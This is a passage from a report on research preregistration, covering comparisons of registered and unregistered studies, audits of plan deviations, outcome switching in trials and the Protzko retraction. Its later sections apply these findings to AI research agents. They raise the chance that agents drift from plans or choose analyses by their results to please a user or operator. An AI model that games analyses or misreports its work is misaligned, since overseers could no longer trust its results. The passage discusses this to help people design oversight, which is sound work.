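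The dates are a problem for this account. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry preceded publication, but 18 of the 25 registered trials started before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. The investigators in those 18 trials can't have registered before their trials began, though they may have registered before seeing the results. And because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, any other change around 2000 explains the drop equally well. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The Institute also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, and journals adopted stricter reporting standards. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot show causation.

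Other medical evidence is mixed. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) mentions one comparison that found no difference between registered and unregistered trials and two that found larger effects in the unregistered ones. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) cites an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, who found no change in p-values near the significance cut-offs after medical journals began requiring registration. The same paper also cites Oostrom (2022), who found that registration requirements reduced sponsorship bias, the tendency of drug trials to favour whoever paid for them.

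### Registered reports

The largest gap comes from psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each registered report and in 152 standard papers, randomly sampled from those containing the phrase "test the hypothesis". *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44% of the registered reports had a positive result, compared with 96% of the standard papers.

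The 96% can't be the true success rate for all the hypotheses psychologists test. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would support only 80% of them. Either researchers search for analyses that support their hypotheses or failures go unpublished, and probably both happen. Registered reports address both problems because journals evaluate the research without knowing its outcome (Chambers and Tzavella, 2021). The 52-point gap therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having a plan.

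Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, measured effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average was 0.18 in 16 registered reports and 0.22 in 73 other preregistered studies, and the difference was not significant. If the journal's promise to publish registered reports were the main reason preregistered studies report smaller effects, one would expect a bigger difference, but 16 reports are too few to settle the question.

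Authors also choose the format. Someone who doubts a famous finding, or expects a null result that journals would otherwise reject, has a good reason to submit a registered report. In a doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O’Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 registered reports to two standard papers and still found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. Matching makes it less likely that the gap comes from comparing different fields, but it can't ensure that the hypotheses were equally likely to be true.

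In *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), Soderberg and colleagues measured quality instead of counting positive results. They had 353 researchers rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers on 19 criteria, judging the methods before reading the results. Registered reports scored higher on average on all 19, with large differences for the rigour of the methods and analysis and slight ones for the novelty of the question. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, so the result is hard to attribute to better researchers. But those researchers may have sent their best-designed studies to the registered format. The Center for Open Science promotes registered reports, and some of its staff helped lead the study.

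Reviewers of a registered report can also fix a bad design before the study starts. This could raise the study's quality even if registering the plan did nothing to limit p-hacking.

### Ordinary preregistration

Van den Akker and colleagues left registered reports out of their comparison to isolate the effect of filing a plan. They took 193 psychology studies that had earned a badge or a $1,000 prize for preregistration. For each, they found an unregistered paper from the same year that cited much of the same literature. The rates of positive results were almost identical, at 69% and 68%. Average effects were a little smaller in the registered studies (0.29 against 0.36), but the difference was not statistically significant.

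Two earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, combined registered reports with ordinary preregistrations and found gaps between registered and unregistered studies. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) did the same with 2,006 sports-science articles published in 2024.

| Comparison | What the authors had registered | Results counted | Positive, registered | Positive, unregistered |
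|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | First hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | First result on the main question | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | All formally stated hypotheses | 48% | 66% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistrations | Planned hypotheses if registered, nearly all results if not | 69% | 68% |
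| Bennett and colleagues | Any preregistration | Papers whose hypotheses were fully supported | 46% | 57% |

The rates for unregistered papers range from 57% to 96%, partly because the teams counted different things. A paper's first or main hypothesis succeeds more often than its minor ones, and Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive.

Van den Akker and colleagues also measured their two groups differently. For registered studies, they counted the results that matched a hypothesis in the plan. Unregistered studies had no plan, so the team counted every result except checks and those labelled exploratory. This brings in many minor results and probably lowers the rate of positive results for unregistered studies, which could hide a real difference between the groups. The team also left out planned hypotheses that authors had dropped from the paper, so the registered rate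 is too high if authors mostly drop hypotheses that failed.

Their estimate is also imprecise. If the true rate in unregistered studies is 68%, their 99% confidence interval allows a rate in registered studies of about 55% to 79%. The 11-point gap in sports science would fit inside that range, so the two studies don't really conflict.

There is also reason to expect little difference, because ordinary preregistration doesn't oblige journals to publish anything, and prizes and badges went only to published papers. If journals still prefer successes, the registered studies they publish will mostly be successes too.

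The clearest differences in the matched comparison were in planning. Of the registered studies, 55% based their sample size on a power analysis, compared with 23% of the unregistered ones. A power analysis calculates how many observations are needed to detect an effect. The median sample size was 216 in the registered studies and 116 in the unregistered ones. Larger samples detect more true effects, which could have offset a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result. Filling in a registration form may have prompted researchers to think about sample size, or careful researchers may be more likely both to register and to collect more data.

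Bennett and colleagues seem too pessimistic in calling their effect negligible. They base this on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, which was 0.07. But V shrinks when one group is much smaller than the other, and they compared 134 registered papers with 1,072 unregistered ones. With equal groups, the same percentages would give a V of about 0.11, which counts as weak on their scale. Registered papers also reported outright failure of their hypotheses almost twice as often as unregistered ones (28% against 15%).

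It's less clear that registration caused this. Eight of the 19 journals required registration for clinical trials but none required it for every study, so the registered group probably contains more trials. Trials may produce fewer positive results than other designs. The registrations for 80 of the 134 registered papers also contained no hypothesis, so they can't have fixed in advance the hypotheses that Bennett and colleagues counted.

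### Registration with and without a detailed plan

Because the American Economic Association's registry makes a pre-analysis plan optional, Brodeur and colleagues could compare registrations with and without one. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 papers reporting randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Of these papers, 83 reported a trial that was registered before it ended. In that group, 44 had a plan and 39 did not.

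Brodeur and colleagues looked for p-hacking with a caliper test, which compares how many z-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) fall just above and just below 1.96, the 5% significance threshold. If nobody selects results, the two counts should be about equal. An excess just above the threshold suggests that researchers pushed results over it or that journals rejected those that fell short. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it misses any p-hacking that moves a result far past the threshold.

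Registration alone seems to have made no difference to how often results were significant or how much significance helped them get published. Among test statistics between 1.46 and 2.46, results from registered papers were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant than results from unregistered papers, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.449). A second method estimated that significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones for registered papers, and 1.67 times as likely for unregistered papers.

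Pre-analysis plans appeared more useful than registration alone. Among registered papers, results near the 5% significance threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant if the paper had a plan. The publication ratio was 1.38 with a plan and 2.09 without. The caliper test showed no difference at the 10% threshold.

This is the best available evidence that a detailed plan does more than a bare registration, but it is fairly weak. Brodeur and colleagues had not registered this part of their analysis and describe it as exploratory. More importantly, in the caliper tests, papers with a plan differed from registered papers without one, but not from unregistered papers. Plans may help, and the economists who registered without one may have been unusually prone to selecting results, for instance because they registered only to satisfy a journal. Or plans may have done nothing,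 and the 39 registered papers without them may have been an odd group.

Late registration also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Only 29 of the 83 papers reported trials that were registered before they started, so some of the others may have been registered after data collection had begun.

The registrations were also often vague. Brodeur and colleagues found entries in which researchers planned to study "female empowerment" or "business practices" without saying how they would measure them. About a third of the estimates in registered papers concerned outcomes that weren't in the registration. The caliper tests showed no clear sign that more specific registrations went with less p-hacking (p = 0.268).

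Economists' randomised trials may have had little p-hacking for a plan to prevent. The publication ratio in Brodeur's earlier work was 4.72 for studies using instrumental variables, a way of estimating causal effects from non-experimental data. A plan might do more in those studies, but none of these comparisons tested that.

Vague registrations are common elsewhere too. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (Poole, Linden and colleagues, 2024) sampled 31 papers with registrations and found that 14 of the registrations lacked the minimum detail needed to assess them. Six of those failed only because they had no analysis plan. Ten of the 14 were for intervention studies, and Poole and colleagues note that the rules for registering clinical trials don't require an analysis plan. When a comparison finds no benefit from registration, the registered group may therefore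 include many studies whose registrations were too vague to restrict the researchers.

### Parapsychology, where a positive result is probably false

Most of these comparisons don't show which positive results are true and which are false. Comparisons in parapsychology come closer, because psychic powers very likely don't exist, so nearly all positive results in that field should be false.

Wiseman and Watt studied a registry that opened at Edinburgh University's Koestler Parapsychology Unit in 2012. Its administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for revisions to almost all of them. Once testing starts, researchers cannot change or withdraw the plan. The registered studies supported 16 of their 100 hypotheses. Unregistered studies published in the same journals over the same period supported 95 of 204, or 47%. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot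 (2019) earlier compared papers in the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which ran an early version of registered reports from 1976 to 1992. The rates of support were 8% for registered papers and 28% for unregistered ones.

If no psychic effect exists, about 5 of 100 hypotheses should succeed by chance, so 16 is still too many. Wiseman and Watt suggest that some experiments may have had poor randomisation or let participants pick up ordinary sensory cues, problems that a preregistered plan does not prevent. Some failures may also be missing from the count, since 13 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had been discontinued or had not yet reported results.

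Self-selection could also explain part of this gap. Sceptics may be more likely than believers to register, and may run tighter experiments. Watt also helped found the registry. But the gap is large, and the comparison covers a whole field rather than a sample. Wiseman and Watt think the review of plans explains why their registry shows a gap when van den Akker and colleagues found none. That is plausible, but the two studies also differ in subject and in how they counted results.

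### Why fewer positive results need not mean fewer false ones

Outside parapsychology, the share of positive results depends on how many hypotheses are true as well as on how researchers analyse their data. If t is the share of hypotheses that are true, w the chance of detecting a true effect and f the false-positive rate, then

share of positive results = t × w + (1 − t) × f

Suppose that half of the hypotheses tested in registered studies are true, and that these studies detect 80% of true effects and have a 5% false-positive rate. They will report 42.5 positive results per 100 studies. The table shows two ways that unregistered studies could report about 55.

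| Per 100 studies | True hypotheses | False-positive rate | True positives | False positives | All positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 50 | 5% | 40 | 2.5 | 42.5 |
| Unregistered, with p-hacking | 50 | 31% | 40 | 15.5 | 55.5 |
| Unregistered, with safer hypotheses | 67 | 5% | 53.6 | 1.7 | 55.3 |

The 31% is Simmons and colleagues' simulated rate for a researcher who exploits three open choices. If the unregistered researchers exploited those choices, the registered studies have 13 fewer false positives per 100. If the unregistered researchers instead tested safer hypotheses, the registered studies have slightly more false positives, even though they report fewer positive results overall. Someone who sees only the totals of 42.5 and 55 cannot tell which happened. The gap in sports science is about this size.

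Smaller samples would also lower the share of positive results, because they would miss more true effects. To show that registration reduces false positives, researchers would have to repeat both registered and unregistered studies and see which results hold up, or compare the two groups on questions whose answers are already known.

### Who chooses to register

Van den Akker and colleagues suggest that researchers who preregister may be more junior, more conscientious or more concerned with good practice. Some of these traits are measurable. Brodeur and colleagues found that trials in the top five economics journals were 25 percentage points more likely to be registered, while single-authored papers were less likely to be registered. Their caliper tests adjust for the journal and several author traits, but adjustments of this kind cannot capture how careful researchers are or how confident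 they are in their hypothesis.

Researchers also choose which studies to register, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the comparison. They might register a prediction that seems certain to succeed, because registration will make the success more impressive, or a doubtful idea, because sceptics would not believe it otherwise.

Random assignment would solve this, but nobody appears to have published a trial yet that randomly assigned researchers to preregister or not. Progress on the nearest effort has been slow. A grant summary on HigherGov, a site that lists US government awards, describes a randomised trial of registered reports that the National Science Foundation agreed to fund. The award now supports a more modest experiment, which the Center for Open Science describes in *The Registered Revisions Project*. When peer reviewers ask for new data or analyses, authors are randomly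 assigned either to continue as usual or to submit a plan for the extra work first. If the editors approve the plan, they agree to accept the paper whatever the new results are.

By the end of May 2025, a pilot at seven journals had randomised 24 manuscripts, and five of those had reached a final decision. The Center has reported that the procedure is workable but not whether it changes the results. The main outcome is the time to a decision, although the project also tracks how often authors report null results. Even a much larger version would test commitments made halfway through a study, after the authors have seen their first results.

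### From human studies to research agents

The statistical case for a detailed plan applies directly to agents. The difference between economics papers with and without plans is harder to apply to them, because it may reflect the kind of economist who writes a plan. Voluntarily spending weeks on a plan suggests some care, but an agent writes one because its instructions require it, so the plan's existence is weak evidence of how the agent will behave. Brodeur and colleagues raise a similar doubt about people, warning that the link between plans and credible results might not last if journals made plans compulsory. An overseer would do better to check which analyses the plan rules out.

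The strong results for registered reports may depend on features that an agent's frozen plan would lack. In psychology and parapsychology, the largest differences between registered and unregistered studies appeared where someone outside the project reviewed the plan first, and registered reports also guaranteed publication. If an operator registers fifty agent studies and releases only the ten that succeeded, the published results will be biased even if every plan was good. To reproduce both safeguards, the overseer would have to approve each plan and commit the operator to releasing every result.

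Self-selection, at least, is much easier to deal with when AI agents do the research. An operator can give the same agent the same task many times and randomly choose which runs must file a plan first. If the data are simulated, the operator knows whether the effect is real and can count the false positives directly. At the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid, a thousand runs with a plan and a thousand without would cost about $3,400.

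## Audits of published studies against their registered plans

Comparisons between registered and unregistered studies tend to assume that researchers followed the plans they registered. Auditors check this by comparing published papers with their registrations. They have found undisclosed changes in a large share of the papers they examined in psychology, economics, political science and medicine. They know much less about why researchers made those changes or whether the changes affected the results, so it is hard to interpret how often changes occur.

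### How an audit works

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, audited every article that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015, when the first one appeared, and November 2017. To earn the badge, authors declared that a permanent plan was available online, and they could list any deviations from it. Nobody at the journal reviewed the plans. The 23 articles had 38 plans, because some articles reported several studies. The audit had five steps:

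1. The auditors looked for each plan and checked that it was public, permanent, read-only and time-stamped. They dropped four plans because they could not establish which document was the final version.
2. They checked that the plan had a minimum of detail: a hypothesis, a list of variables and how to measure them, a sample size, a procedure and a statistical model. Seven more plans failed, six of them for lack of any statistical analysis, which left 27.
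3. They split each plan and each paper into six comparable items: hypothesis, variables, sample size, exclusion criteria, procedure and analysis.
4. Two raters coded each item independently and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.
5. Where an item deviated from the plan, they searched the article, its supplements and the badge application for an acknowledgement. If the authors admitted to one new exclusion rule but not to another, the item still counted as an undisclosed deviation.

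The auditors then asked the authors to correct any errors in the coding. Of the 23 corresponding authors, 19 replied, and their comments changed 14 of the 162 codes. Eleven of those changed from an undisclosed deviation to no deviation, in some cases because the auditors had misread the rule for ending data collection. An audit that skips this step probably overstates the number of undisclosed deviations a little.

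Much of an audit consists of deciding whether the plan and the paper describe the same thing. One plan in the sample used the term "racial prejudice" where the paper used "racial bias". In Poole and colleagues' audit of autism journals, which reused this coding scheme, the two coders' agreement scored 0.58 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Vague plans are even harder to audit. If a plan lists some possible predictors and the paper reports one exact model that uses them, the paper fits the plan, but so would many others. Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt in such cases and coded no deviation. In an audit of 20 gambling studies that Claesen and colleagues summarise, Heirene and colleagues used a separate category and could not judge adherence for 40.6% of their scores. Giving the benefit of the doubt makes vague plans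 look better than precise ones. An overseer who ranked research agents by how rarely they deviated would have the same problem, because agents could most easily get a clean record by registering very little.

### Results in psychology and the social sciences

Claesen and colleagues audited 27 studies and found no deviations from the registered plan in two. In one other study, the authors disclosed every deviation. In the remaining 24, the authors deviated from at least one item in the plan without fully disclosing it, and in nine of these they disclosed no deviations.

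| Item | Studies that disclosed all deviations | Studies with an undisclosed deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 6 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Exclusion criteria | 5 of 27 | 12 of 27 |
| Statistical analysis | 5 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Most of the differences in sample size were small. The changes to exclusions and analyses are more worrying, because researchers can p-hack by varying those choices. Twelve studies applied exclusion rules that were not in their plans, and only four of them fully disclosed this. Fourteen reported unplanned analyses, and three of those labelled all of them as unplanned. Seven used a different statistical model from the one they had registered, and four of those disclosed the change.

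This was a small sample from one journal, at a time when preregistration was new to psychology. Van den Akker has since led two much larger audits. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* (2023) compared the hypotheses in 459 registrations with those in the published articles. Authors omitted a registered hypothesis in 224 studies (52%), added one in 227 (57%), and changed the direction of a prediction in 79 (18%). They almost never changed which hypothesis they called primary. The first two percentages correspond to totals of roughly 430 and 400 rather than 459, so the auditors evidently could not settle every question for every study.

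In the other audit, *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues examined 300 studies from 40 journals that had earned a badge or prize for preregistration between 2017 and 2020. They checked whether someone could run each study properly from the registration alone, and whether the paper matched the registration. Registrations often lacked the necessary detail, and undisclosed deviations were frequent, mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria. Longer templates usually produced more usable plans.

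These problems may not fade as researchers gain experience with preregistration. Van den Akker and colleagues found no change over time. Heirene and colleagues found that registrations became more specific between 2017 and 2020 and that researchers kept to them better, but their sample was one-fifteenth the size.

Autism research looks slightly better than Claesen and colleagues' sample, although the numbers are tiny. Poole and colleagues fully assessed 14 studies. One had no deviations, three disclosed them all, and ten had at least one undisclosed deviation. At least five of the registrations they had sampled were retrospective, meaning the researchers uploaded them after the study began. Neither coding scheme they used includes a check for this.

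Of the 54 sports-science papers that Bennett and colleagues could compare with a registered hypothesis, 13 (24%) reported a different one.

### Outcome switching in medical trials

A clinical trial usually has one primary outcome, which is the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked, and several secondary outcomes. Outcome switching means reporting a different primary outcome from the registered one, or adding or dropping outcomes after registration.

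The COMPare project, run by Goldacre and colleagues, tried to correct such cases as they appeared. For six weeks the team checked every trial in five leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. All five endorse standards that require authors to report the outcomes they specified in advance. The team found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%) and wrote to the journal about each one. According to *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, a chapter in the online textbook *Evaluating What Works*, some journals were reluctant to publish the letters, and the editors' replies showed "extensive misunderstandings" about correct outcome reporting.

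The broadest evidence comes from *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a meta-analysis in *BMJ Open* that combined 89 earlier audits, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome (based on 6,314 studies) and 50% to 75% had one in a secondary outcome (based on 1,436 studies).

Those ranges describe the average audit, but individual audits vary widely. A new audit of primary outcomes could plausibly find a discrepancy rate anywhere from 10% to 68%. The meta-analysis was also meant to count undisclosed discrepancies, but could not because 57 of the 89 audits did not report whether authors had disclosed them. In addition, 35 of the audits did not report which version of the registry entry they had used. Investigators can update an entry during a trial, so a comparison with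 the latest version can miss a change that a comparison with the original would reveal.

| Audit | Studies | What the auditors compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claesen and colleagues | 27 in psychology | Six items | 89% had an undisclosed deviation |
| Poole and colleagues | 14 in autism research | The same six items | 71% had an undisclosed deviation |
| Heirene and colleagues | 20 in gambling research | Whole plan | 65% had an undisclosed deviation |
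| *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* | 459 in psychology | Hypotheses | 60% omitted, added or altered a hypothesis |
| COMPare | 67 medical trials | All outcomes | 87% had a discrepancy |
| *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* | 6,314, mostly medical trials | Primary outcomes | 29–37% had a discrepancy |

The more items an auditor compares, the more likely a study is to differ from its plan on at least one of them. If each of six items independently had an 80% chance of matching the plan, only 26% of studies would match on all six. The last row covers only primary outcomes, so its lower rate doesn't mean that medical researchers follow their plans more closely.

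Researchers evidently don't always keep to detailed plans either. Claesen and colleagues also cite an audit by Ofosu and Posner of 93 pre-analysis plans in economics and political science. More than a third of the papers departed from the planned hypotheses. In 18%, the authors tested unregistered hypotheses, and 82% of those papers did not disclose this.

### Why researchers depart from their plans

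When Claesen and colleagues asked authors about their deviations, they got mundane explanations: reviewers had requested changes, the plan had contained typing errors, or a detail had seemed too trivial to mention. Several authors said that removing duplicate internet addresses from an online sample was standard practice, so they had left it out of the plan or the paper. But they were explaining their own undisclosed deviations, and few would volunteer that they had dropped an analysis because it failed. The audits don't include counts of how often each reason applies, so the evidence is mostly examples.

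Plans that turn out to be infeasible are well documented, partly because the auditors ran into the problem themselves. Poole and colleagues had planned to keep drawing papers at random until they reached their target, but so many intervention studies had registrations with too little detail to assess that they excluded these studies from the second draw. Bennett and colleagues had planned to compare four tiers of journals, but merged the bottom two because the lowest published too few articles. They disclosed the change and reported the original analysis in a supplement.

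Claesen and colleagues found mistakes that were visible in the documents. One plan had "left-skewed" where the paper had "right-skewed", and some authors had apparently pasted in the same analysis for two different studies.

A switch to a better method is also easy to document, but harder to judge. One team had registered a single test covering two outcomes but ran a separate test for each. They explained that the outcomes were only weakly correlated, which made the two approaches equivalent, and that separate tests allowed a more direct comparison of the rival hypotheses. The argument is sensible, but the team could only have learned the correlation from the data, and by then they could also have known which approach gave the more attractive answer.

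The evidence about what reviewers requested comes only from authors' accounts. Some journals publish their peer reviews, so an auditor could check those accounts against the reviews, but none of these audits did.

There is almost no direct evidence about researchers forgetting what they registered. Five of the studies that Claesen and colleagues audited left out a registered analysis, and three of those did not fully disclose the omission. The researchers could have forgotten the analysis or hidden an unwelcome result.

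Preregistration is meant to prevent changes driven by the results, but it is hard to show through audits that such changes are common. If researchers mostly added hypotheses to fit their findings, the added hypotheses should be statistically significant more often than the registered ones. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* tested for this pattern and, contrary to expectation, did not find sufficient evidence of it among added or changed hypotheses. One would most expect to see an effect among omitted hypotheses, since an author who drops a failed hypothesis usually drops its result too, but the test for these probably had too little statistical power.

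Investigators had a motive to switch outcomes, since many of those running the later heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin reviewed could have reported a success by doing so. But a discrepancy between a registry entry and a paper doesn't show whether the researchers were careless, had good reason for the change or were dishonest. It seems safest to treat the audit figures as an upper limit on how often researchers changed a registered plan to suit their results in ways the auditors could detect. The figures would not include p-hacking within the limits of a vague plan.

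### Which departures are justified

In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), Lakens argues that researchers should sometimes depart from a plan, and discusses five situations: an unforeseen event, an error in the plan, missing information, a violated assumption and a failed auxiliary hypothesis. An auxiliary hypothesis is something researchers take for granted when they run the test, such as that a sad film makes participants sad.

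Lakens argues that readers should judge each departure from a plan by how it affects the severity of the test and the validity of the inference. A departure can improve one and reduce the other. Suppose a plan specifies a test that assumes equal variation in both groups, but the data show that one group varies five times as much as the other. The planned test may then give a misleading p-value. Switching to a test without that assumption makes the inference more valid, but a reader has to consider whether the researcher would have switched if the planned test had given the desired result.

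Willroth and Atherton (2024) offer more practical rules. A departure is probably justified if the study cannot go ahead without it, for instance because someone forgot to collect a variable, or if it clearly improves the research. If the new method is only a matter of preference, such as a reviewer's favourite statistic, the researcher should keep the registered analysis as the main one and report the alternative beside it. Researchers should avoid arbitrary changes that make a positive result easier to get.

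One example of an arbitrary change to a registered plan is switching from a two-sided test, which counts an effect in either direction, to a one-sided test. Suppose the estimate is 1.8 standard errors above zero. The registered two-sided test gives p = 0.072, and a one-sided test in the direction of the result gives p = 0.036. A researcher who switches whenever it makes a result significant has a false-positive rate of 10% instead of 5%.

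Willroth and Atherton also provide a table for reporting departures from the plan. For each departure, researchers quote the original wording, describe the change, give its type and reason, and explain how it might affect a reader's interpretation. They also state whether it happened before data collection, during it, before anyone had access to the data, after access but before the results were known, or after. A separate part of the table covers "unregistered steps", which are decisions the researcher had to make that the plan did not cover.

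One of their own entries concerns a registered analysis of how rural a person's county was, in three categories. The plan did not specify whether the model should treat the categories as separate groups or as points on a scale. Because of a misunderstanding, the first author ran the scale version before learning that the team had intended separate groups. They reported both versions, which agreed, and recorded that they made the change after they knew the results.

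#### An extra child

Claesen and colleagues describe a study with a registered sample of 80 children. The researchers recruited one too many by mistake, analysed all 81, and disclosed the error. Even a researcher who deliberately tested the data at 80 children, and added one more only if the result was not significant, would raise the false-positive rate only from 5% to about 5.5%, because the two tests share nearly all their data. Yet a strict count of deviations would rate this study the same as one that replaced its main analysis.

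#### A new primary outcome

The *BMJ Open* meta-analysis reproduces a more serious example, from a trial of focused ultrasound on the brain to treat tremor. The registered primary outcome was the severity of complications at the time of the procedure. Effectiveness was a secondary outcome, which the investigators would measure on a standard tremor scale at some point in the following 12 months. In the published paper, the primary outcome was the change in hand tremor after three months, calculated from selected items in two parts of that scale.

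The paper's main question is therefore about benefit, while the registered one was about safety. The registration also doesn't specify which parts of the scale to use or when. If the investigators could have used any of three scores at any of four follow-up visits, they had 12 possible tests. Twelve independent tests at the 5% significance level would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive. Scores from the same patients are correlated, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

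The investigators may have chosen the score before seeing the results and recorded it in a fuller protocol, which is why some researchers recommend checking papers against protocols. But the registration fails at its main purpose because it can't rule out that they chose the score afterward.

### Who checks

Willroth and Atherton surveyed psychology editors, who reported comparing 65% of the registered papers they handled with their plans before publication. Of the 170 editors approached, 34 responded. They preregistered 60% of their own research on average, so they are probably keener on preregistration than most editors. Only 9% said that their journal tells reviewers to check for deviations from the plan, while 35% said that it has no formal procedure and 32% did not know.

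Records of reviews suggest less checking. In a study of 201 papers in PLOS journals, reviewers or editors mentioned the registration in 18% of cases. Auditors find deviations so often that a careful reader would usually have had something to report, though some reviewers and editors may have checked, found nothing wrong and not mentioned it.

Part of the problem is that peer reviewers disagree about who should compare a medical trial's paper with its registration. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, a 2013 survey, asked 676 recent reviewers, and 31% chose the academic editor, 26% the managing editor and 25% the peer reviewer.

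Giving reviewers information about a study's registration does not seem to be enough to reduce discrepancies between the registration and the published paper. The PRE-REPORT trial tested this at medical journals and found no effect. Reviewers who receive the information still have to take the time to compare two documents, and may think it is someone else's job. A more direct approach is to assign one reviewer only to that comparison, which *Discrepancy review* tested for feasibility. Software that compares plans with papers could reduce the work.

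In registered reports, peer reviewers compare the finished study with its plan, and Claesen and colleagues suspect that this works better than relying on authors to disclose deviations. But they cite Hardwicke and Ioannidis, who found in 2018 that some of the plans journals had accepted were not available to readers.

*Psychological Science* has since dropped its badges, according to Poole and colleagues. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* reports that the journal now requires authors to state their deviations and encourages them to use Willroth and Atherton's table. Disclosing a deviation should do authors little harm. Editors in the survey rated how deviations would affect their view of a paper on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral. They gave 3.3 to a deviation that was disclosed and explained, and 1.3 to one that came to light only during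 peer review. Concealing a deviation can therefore hurt a paper substantially, but authors can expect to avoid this if reviewers rarely check for deviations.

### The Protzko retraction

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by Protzko and colleagues, including Nosek, probably the best-known advocate of preregistration. Four laboratories had each discovered new effects, 16 in all, and then repeated their own and one another's experiments. The paper reported that 86% of the replications succeeded and credited rigorous practices, including large samples and preregistration. It also stated that the authors had preregistered the analyses.

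Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, went through the project's public records. They found registrations for the individual experiments but none for the analysis that supported the claim in the title. Earlier documents also described a different purpose, learning whether effects shrink as researchers repeat a study. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, citing the false statements about preregistration. It also said that the authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data and had reported their work incompletely. The authors accepted that the statements about preregistration were wrong and agreed to the retraction on that ground, but disputed the other criticisms.

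The paper had passed peer review at a prominent journal, although reviewers might be expected to check the registrations for a paper on this subject. Its authors made the mistake despite being experts in preregistration. Poole and colleagues found a minor version of the problem in two autism papers, which linked to registrations for larger projects that did not cover the analysis in the paper.

An operator of research agents could easily make a similar error. The operator could freeze a plan for each of 200 agent runs and truthfully report that every run was preregistered. But if the operator decides how to combine the runs only after they finish, the headline result was not preregistered. An auditor therefore needs to find the registration for the specific claim rather than count registered runs.

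### Which causes an agent would share

The rates in these audits are a poor guide to how often agents will deviate, because they come from academics with teaching loads, co-authors and years between the plan and the paper. The individual causes of deviation are more useful, since one can consider whether each depends on those conditions.

A plan may prove infeasible whoever is running the analysis, because a dataset lacks a column that its documentation lists or a model fails to fit. Willroth and Atherton point out that the few studies in Claesen and colleagues' sample with no deviations had fairly simple designs or extended earlier work. If the same is true of agents, a good record on routine tasks will not predict how well they keep to a plan in unfamiliar research.

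An agent can mistakenly register one exclusion rule and write code that applies another, just as a person can. Typing errors in the plan matter less if the plan is a script.

A person may forget a plan they last read two years ago, while an agent can easily reread it before every step. But a long task can push the plan out of the text that the model is working from, and agents do drift from their plans during a run. The misunderstandings between co-authors that Willroth and Atherton describe could recur when several agents divide up a study and only one has the plan.

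The availability of a better method should be a weaker excuse for agents than for human researchers to depart from a registered plan, because new statistical techniques rarely appear in the few hours between an agent's plan and its results. An agent that finds a better method halfway through has most likely learned something from the data, so an overseer should still ask for the registered analysis. Audits of human papers can't establish whether agents also depart from their plans because a result disappoints them or their operator, so that needs to be tested in experiments.

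An agent working alone gets instructions from its operator, though it gets no requests from journal reviewers. An operator who reads a preliminary result and types "try it without the outliers" has caused a deviation after seeing the data, even though the agent only followed the instruction. A log of the agent's actions alone would show a new exclusion rule with no explanation, so the log should also include the operator's messages.

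## How AI agents behave when the analysis is left open

In 2026 several teams gave AI agents a dataset and a question, let them choose the analysis, and compared the answers. The answers often differed, for three reasons that are easy to confuse. An agent may make different choices each time it runs, just as two careful statisticians might choose differently. A user may steer the agent by stating a belief or asking for a particular answer. Or the agent may select on results, trying several analyses and reporting one because of the estimate it produced.

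Each cause needs a different test. Researchers can measure variation between runs by repeating the same task, and steering by changing the prompt. To detect selection on results, they need either a log of everything the agent tried or a rerun on different data to see whether it still picks the same analysis. Most of the studies ran only one or two of these tests. An agent that ignores a biased prompt may still be choosing its analysis based on the results, and disagreement between two agents doesn't necessarily mean that either is biased.

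### Different answers from the same agent

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ten years of trading data on a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A hundred copies ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fifty on Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked alone on six questions about how the market had changed.

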